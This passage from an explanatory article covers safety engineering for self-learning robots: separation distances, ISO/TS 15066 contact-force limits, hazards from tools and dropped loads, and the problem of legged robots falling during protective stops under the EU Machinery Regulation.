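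Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. With an allowance of 20 centimetres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking strength, the distance falls to about half a metre.

The other method allows contact but limits its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification whose content the 2025 standard largely absorbed, set different limits for different parts of the body. For a person trapped against something, the limits were 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. AMBIDEX's rule permitted any force below 100 newtons, so it would have allowed contact well above the limit for the face.

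These limits suit a robot that discovers its own skills. If a new skill would move the robot at 3 metres per second but the safety controller allows only 1, the robot moves at 1 or stops. The protection works from the first minute of practice, as D'Kitty's cap on motor power did, and an inspector can check it with a force gauge. It has to run separately from the learned policy so that learning cannot change the limits. Using conventional safety equipment also avoids the argument about what counts as self-evolving.

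The limits have gaps. A force of 50 newtons is mild when a soft pad spreads it over 10 square centimetres, because the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force applied through one square millimetre of a blade produces a thousand times that pressure. The standard requires the installer to consider the tool, so a robot sold with a knife would need further protection. But the warehouse robot might learn to pick up a box cutter left on a shelf, and an assessment of its padded gripper would not cover that.

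Dropped loads are another problem. A 10-kilogram crate that falls from 1.5 metres hits the floor or someone's foot at 5.4 metres per second, even if the arm was barely moving. The Regulation requires that a machine not drop what it is holding, including when the power fails, and a gripper that stays closed without power can ensure this. But such a gripper doesn't prevent a drop if a learned skill commands it to open. A simple interlock could keep the gripper shut until a sensor detects that something else is supporting the crate, which would also prevent the robot from throwing it.

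### Robots that fall when they stop

Stopping is usually the safest response to an unexpected movement. Industrial machines can cut power immediately, brake and then cut power, or brake and keep the power on. A robot on a wide, wheeled base can stop in any of these ways. A two-legged robot that loses power mid-stride will probably fall, and one that keeps its power on depends on the same balance controller that may have caused the unexpected movement.

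A protective stop could then injure the person it is meant to protect. With the figures in the example, the system has to trigger the stop when a person is 1.09 metres away. If that person keeps walking towards the robot, they may be only 20 centimetres from it when it stops moving. If a robot 1.7 metres tall then toppled towards them, it would hit them.

The Regulation allows better ways to stop a robot than cutting the power. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary. Separate rules on travel require a self-propelled machine to slow down, stop and stay still safely in all the ground conditions its maker allows. A humanoid could kneel before switching off, using a reserve battery if the main one fails. But if it had learned to kneel, that movement would probably be a safety function, which would again raise the question of whether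 it needs outside assessment.

Standards for such machines are at an earlier stage than those for robot arms. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. It was still a working draft that year, and ISO standards often take about three years to write, so it may not be ready when the Regulation takes effect. Without it, makers have to show for themselves that their robots can stop safely. The simplest way is to keep people farther away than the robot could reach if it fell.
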